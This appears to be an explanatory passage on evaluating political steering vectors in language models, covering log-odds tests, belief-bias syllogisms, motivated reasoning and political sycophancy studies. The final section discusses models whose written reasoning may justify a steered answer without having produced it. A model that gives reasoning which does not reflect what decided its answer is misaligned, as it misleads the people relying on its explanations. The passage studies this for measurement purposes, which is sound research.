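L = 0.5n

A researcher then steers the model leftward, which adds 1 to L. If only the stance has moved, L = 1 + 0.5n. The intercept (the value at n = 0) has changed, but the slope is still 0.5. If the model has also become less responsive to evidence, the slope might fall to 0.2. The table gives the probability of supporting the raise.

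| Evidence shown | Unsteered: 0.5n | Stance moved: 1 + 0.5n | Less responsive: 1 + 0.2n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four studies against | 12% | 27% | 55% |
| Two against | 27% | 50% | 65% |
| None | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| Two in favour | 73% | 88% | 80% |
| Four in favour | 88% | 95% | 86% |

The two steered models give the same opinion when shown no evidence, so asking only for their opinions can't distinguish them. After four studies against the raise, the model with a slope of 0.5 opposes it, while the model with a slope of 0.2 still supports it.

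Comparing probabilities can also mislead. Four favourable studies raise support by 38 percentage points in the unsteered model but by 22 in the model with only its stance moved, because the second model started closer to 100 per cent. Both models have the same slope in log-odds, so researchers should convert the answers to log-odds before comparing slopes.

One slope isn't enough if a model responds differently to the two sides. Let n⁺ and n⁻ be the numbers of studies for and against, and give each its own slope:

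L = b + s⁺n⁺ − s⁻n⁻

Suppose leftward steering leaves s⁺ at 0.5 but reduces s⁻ to 0.1. Four favourable studies still give 95 per cent support, the same as if only the stance had moved. But four unfavourable studies give 65 per cent support, instead of the 27 per cent expected if only the stance had moved. A test with only favourable studies would miss this bias.

A change of slope can be legitimate. If steering makes a model give more weight to jobs, a study of job losses should affect its recommendation more. To separate values from the treatment of evidence, a researcher can also ask the model a factual question, such as whether the raise would reduce employment. A change in values alone should not change the intercept or the slope of its answers.

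To check whether a steered model rates studies lower when their findings conflict with the stance it was steered towards, a researcher can show it two versions of the same study, with the same method and sample but opposite findings, and ask it to rate the quality of each. The unsteered model should do the same task, because its ratings may also depend on the finding. Even a fair-minded reader may trust a study less because its result is surprising. Steering has added bias if, compared with the unsteered model, the difference between the two ratings shifts in favour of the side the model was steered towards.

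The result also depends on which tokens the researcher steers. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama experiment, the standard method raised honesty to 75 out of 100 when it steered every token, including the prompt, but only to 38 when it steered the answer alone. Steering the prompt changes the model's activations as it reads the evidence. If a stance vector lowers the slope when added to every token, but not when added only after the studies, the bias probably arises as the model reads the studies.

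### Valid arguments with unwelcome conclusions

Logic problems are a stricter test, because an argument's validity doesn't depend on anyone's values. Language models, like people, tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions and reject those with unbelievable ones. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) used steering to reduce this tendency in six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

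One of their valid arguments has an absurd conclusion: everything with fins lives in the desert, dolphins have fins, so dolphins live in the desert. An invalid one has a true conclusion: all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers. The researchers scored the models by

accuracy × (1 − belief bias)

where belief bias is the gap in accuracy between arguments on which logic and belief agree and arguments on which they conflict. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time when they agree and 65 per cent when they conflict has an overall accuracy of 80 per cent and a bias of 0.30, which gives a score of 56.

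For each argument, they made an abstract version by replacing words such as "flowers" with letters. They trained a small network to take the activation for an argument in words and predict an activation from the abstract versions, then moved the model's activation part of the way towards that prediction. The average score on English arguments rose from 58.1 to 97.0.

This shows that steering can make judgements of validity depend less on content. But the method computes a new target for each argument, so we can't conclude that a fixed political vector would leave those judgements unchanged.

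The added network may also do part of the reasoning. Maraia and colleagues trained it to aim for abstract arguments with the same validity as the worded argument and away from those with the opposite validity, using only abstract arguments the model had judged correctly. The steered models did 4 to 17 per cent better on worded arguments than the original models did on abstract ones. Maraia and colleagues attribute this to reduced noise, but the network could also have caused it by learning to recognise valid forms and passing the answer to the model.

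The design would suit a political test with partisan appeal in place of believability:

| | Conclusion favours the raise | Conclusion opposes the raise |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All policies that raise pay are good. A $15 minimum wage raises pay. So it is good. | All policies that cost jobs are bad. A $15 minimum wage costs jobs. So it is bad. |
| Invalid | All good policies raise pay. A $15 minimum wage raises pay. So it is good. | All bad policies cost jobs. A $15 minimum wage costs jobs. So it is bad. |

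The researcher should ask the model whether the conclusion follows, not whether it is true. If leftward steering changes only the stance, the model should accept the same arguments as before. If the model starts accepting the invalid argument for the raise and rejecting the valid one against it, the vector has affected its reasoning. The researcher should also report the direction of the bias, because the belief-bias measure gives only its size.

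### Do models reason like partisans?

In motivated reasoning, people process information in a way that leads to a conclusion they want. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026) repeated four political experiments on ten language models. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position on an energy law. The researchers gave the models the same information and instructions, without assigning them a persona.

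The models didn't reproduce the human pattern. The highest rank correlation between a model's average answers and the human ones was 0.53, and most were much lower or not significant. In 18 of the 40 combinations of model and study, at least one condition had too few usable answers from the model for a comparison.

A politically steered model might still reason with bias. A reminder of party loyalty should have little effect on a model that hasn't been given a party, but a persona or a steering vector might give it one. Pate and colleagues cite two 2025 papers, by Dash and colleagues and by Cho and colleagues, in which personas biased models in ways resembling motivated reasoning.

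Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues (2026), in *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models*, asked models to respond to messages as a neutral, left-leaning or right-leaning social media user. Without a political role, the models generally didn't endorse messages that used persuasion techniques. Partisan roles polarised their endorsements, especially of those messages. This could mean the models judged bad arguments more leniently when the conclusion matched their assigned politics. Or they may have recognised that the arguments were weak but endorsed the messages because they predicted a partisan would. Asking the models to rate the arguments separately would help distinguish these explanations.

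Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested 13 models on 450 political dilemmas and found something closer to a change of intercept alone. Personas in the system prompt mainly changed a model's starting stance and had little effect on how far it moved after a user stated an opinion or identity. But a user's opinion isn't evidence about a policy, so the constant slope shows only that the personas left the models about as easily swayed as before.

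A model's judgements on other tasks may be harder to shift than its answers to a political questionnaire. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, persona and ideology changed a model's probability that a message was hate speech by at most 0.13 standard deviations.

A role can still damage reasoning on questions unrelated to it. *Bias Runs Deep* (2023) reports that models playing a physically disabled person scored 33 per cent lower on reasoning tests, on average, than the same models playing an able-bodied person. The models were acting out a stereotype, and a vector built from instructions to argue like a partisan could have a similar effect if the model's training data portrays that side as careless with logic.

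### Does the written reasoning decide anything?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but a steered model's written reasoning may not be what led to its answer. Steering acts on the model while it writes both, so it could directly push the model to recommend a higher minimum wage and also produce a matching argument that lists and weighs the studies.

Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably remove bias. In Maraia and colleagues' experiment, it raised the average score on English arguments from 58.1 to 72.0, far below the 97.0 they reached by steering. For Mistral 7B, it raised the score only from 30.2 to 34.3. The researchers suggest that the written steps can rely on the same shortcuts as the answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* likewise found that explicit reasoning doesn't consistently make a model's political positions more moderate.

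These results show that written reasoning can fail to correct a bias, but they don't show whether the reasoning influences the answer. A model might follow its written steps and still reach a biased conclusion because the steps are biased.

To find out, a researcher could exchange the reasoning between steered and unsteered runs. The researcher first collects arguments written with and without steering, then has the model give its final answer after each kind, again with and without steering. Here is an invented result, given as log-odds of supporting the raise:

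| | Answer given without steering | Answer given with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written without steering | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Reasoning written with steering | 0.2 | 1.1 |

In this example, the steered reasoning adds only 0.2, while steering the answer adds 0.9 whichever argument comes before it. The written argument would then mostly justify a position that the vector produced directly. If the two numbers were swapped, most of the effect would come through the written argument. In the right-hand column, the vector must act only on the final answer, because otherwise it would also change how the model reads the argument.

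Steered text could still influence the answer just by stating it. An argument that begins "The wage should clearly go up" may sway the model regardless of what follows, so the researcher should repeat the exchange after deleting every sentence that states a verdict. The researcher can also edit a premise, for example by changing an employment loss of 2 per cent to 20 per cent, and let the model continue. If its recommendation never changes in response to such edits, the stated evidence probably doesn't determine it.

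Steering might also change how a model reasons without changing what it concludes. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found separate directions for habits such as backtracking, testing examples and expressing uncertainty in two DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which are trained to reason at length. Adding or subtracting these directions changed how often the habits appeared on 50 new tasks. A researcher could count the same habits in political answers and compare how often they appear when the evidence supports the steered position and when it opposes it. If a model backtracks only when the evidence opposes that position, it is checking its reasoning selectively, even if it still solves algebra problems correctly.
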